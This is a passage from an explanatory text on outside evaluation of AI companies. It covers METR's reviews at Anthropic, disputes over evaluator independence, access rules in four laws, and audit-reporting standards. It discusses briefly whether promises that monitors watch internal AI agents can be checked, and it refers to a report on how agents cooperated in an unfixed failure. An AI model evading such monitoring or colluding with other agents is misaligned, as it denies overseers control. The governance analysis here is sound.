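METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR relied on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so an evaluator with access only to the released models could hardly have judged this.

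METR's other report from the same project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

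Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it doesn't, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Anthropic's own criteria for independence concern money and operations. For example, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

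METR's disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence against the first objection, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left it out, but it doesn't answer the third objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

The staff shortage is hard to fix quickly. METR is now working at both companies, and its team at Anthropic has six people. The same few organisations also carry out most of the investigations that outsiders rely on to judge the companies. If one of them made a serious mistake, few others would have the skills and access to notice.

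Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results of such access are useful. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and that its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could join discussions about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing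 a friendly one.

Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal because it described its methods but left out the prompts and code. The later redactions at Anthropic show a more serious obstacle: evaluators with more access can find it harder to publish their evidence. The most informative records are often the ones a company least wants competitors to see.

### What four laws require

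Voluntary agreements on outside evaluation cover a handful of AI companies. The makers of credit, hiring and welfare models seldom invite outside evaluators, so access to their models depends mostly on the law.

| Law | Who may look | At what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor hired by the employer or the tool's vendor | Selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one |
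| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, and notified bodies for some biometric systems | Documentation and datasets; more only if these prove insufficient | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents, and the model through an interface or other means, including source code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
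| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly auditors, approved researchers and the Commission | All relevant data and premises for auditors; specified data for researchers | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor has a right of access | The developer's published framework and reports; incident reports go to the state | $1 million per violation |

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from relying heavily on an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer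 can keep using a tool after publishing a poor result.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses no such tool or is ignoring the law.

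In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies most models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include the hypothetical lender's 500-tree model. The developer of such a model certifies its own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the model before it goes on sale. Once the model is on sale, a national authority can demand its documentation and its training, validation and test data. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found the other evidence insufficient.

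The definition of source code matters for complex models, because the program that trained the lender's trees may contain none of the 32,000 numbers in the finished model. The act is clearer about notified bodies, which can get access to a trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort, but these bodies don't assess credit models.

Under the original text, these high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

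The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for large-scale risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, independent outsiders should usually take part in the evaluation. A company is exempt if it searches early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator, so the shortage of evaluators can also weaken this commitment.

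Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study large-scale risks, though a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

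California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

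### Duties that the granted access cannot check

Enforcing a legal duty depends on somebody being able to check whether a company has fulfilled it. Local Law 144 comes closest to meeting this condition, because auditors can calculate selection rates from decisions without access to the model. But nobody has a reliable list of the employers that should have been audited.

SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose a company promises in its framework that monitors read every action its internal agents take. An outsider who can only use the released chatbot cannot check this. The state would probably depend on a whistleblower, an incident or a lawsuit to find out. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to check a similar promise there, but only because Anthropic chose to give them access.

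The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, but compliance is sometimes hard to judge. An authority could assess a short rule list by reading the rules. For a model made of 500 decision trees, different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations, and the authority would have to decide which was good enough. More access would let it check the calculations, but it would still need a standard for a sufficient explanation.

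The Digital Services Act gives auditors the widest access of the four laws and requires them to judge whether a platform's measures against large-scale risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Two auditors could see the same files and still disagree, as in the dispute over COMPAS. More access can't help much with duties like these until legislators or standards bodies define what counts as a pass.

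### Making an audit readable

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for reporting who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the result. Most of the evaluation reports examined in the paper left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the kind of access the auditors had.

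The Hugging Face report contains most of the information needed for such a card. It lists the investigators, the questions and the excluded subjects, and describes the data, the payment policy and OpenAI's power to redact. Readers can tell from this that the report is good evidence about how the agents cooperated but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. Outsiders would find the analysis harder to review because they don't have the transcripts or the prompts that METR gave its AI agents.

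Transluce plans to report its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. The standard could make it easier to compare what different companies allow. But it can't improve evaluators' terms unless they are willing to refuse assessments that fall below the minimum, which is difficult when the company can invite someone else.

Standards for auditors are less developed than in finance. The Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold that platform certain other services in the previous 12 months. It also limits audit firms to ten consecutive years with the same client and forbids fees that depend on the result. For AI more generally, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how a company manages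 its AI, but not whether a particular credit model treats applicants fairly or whether anyone knows what a feature such as util_6m_adj means.
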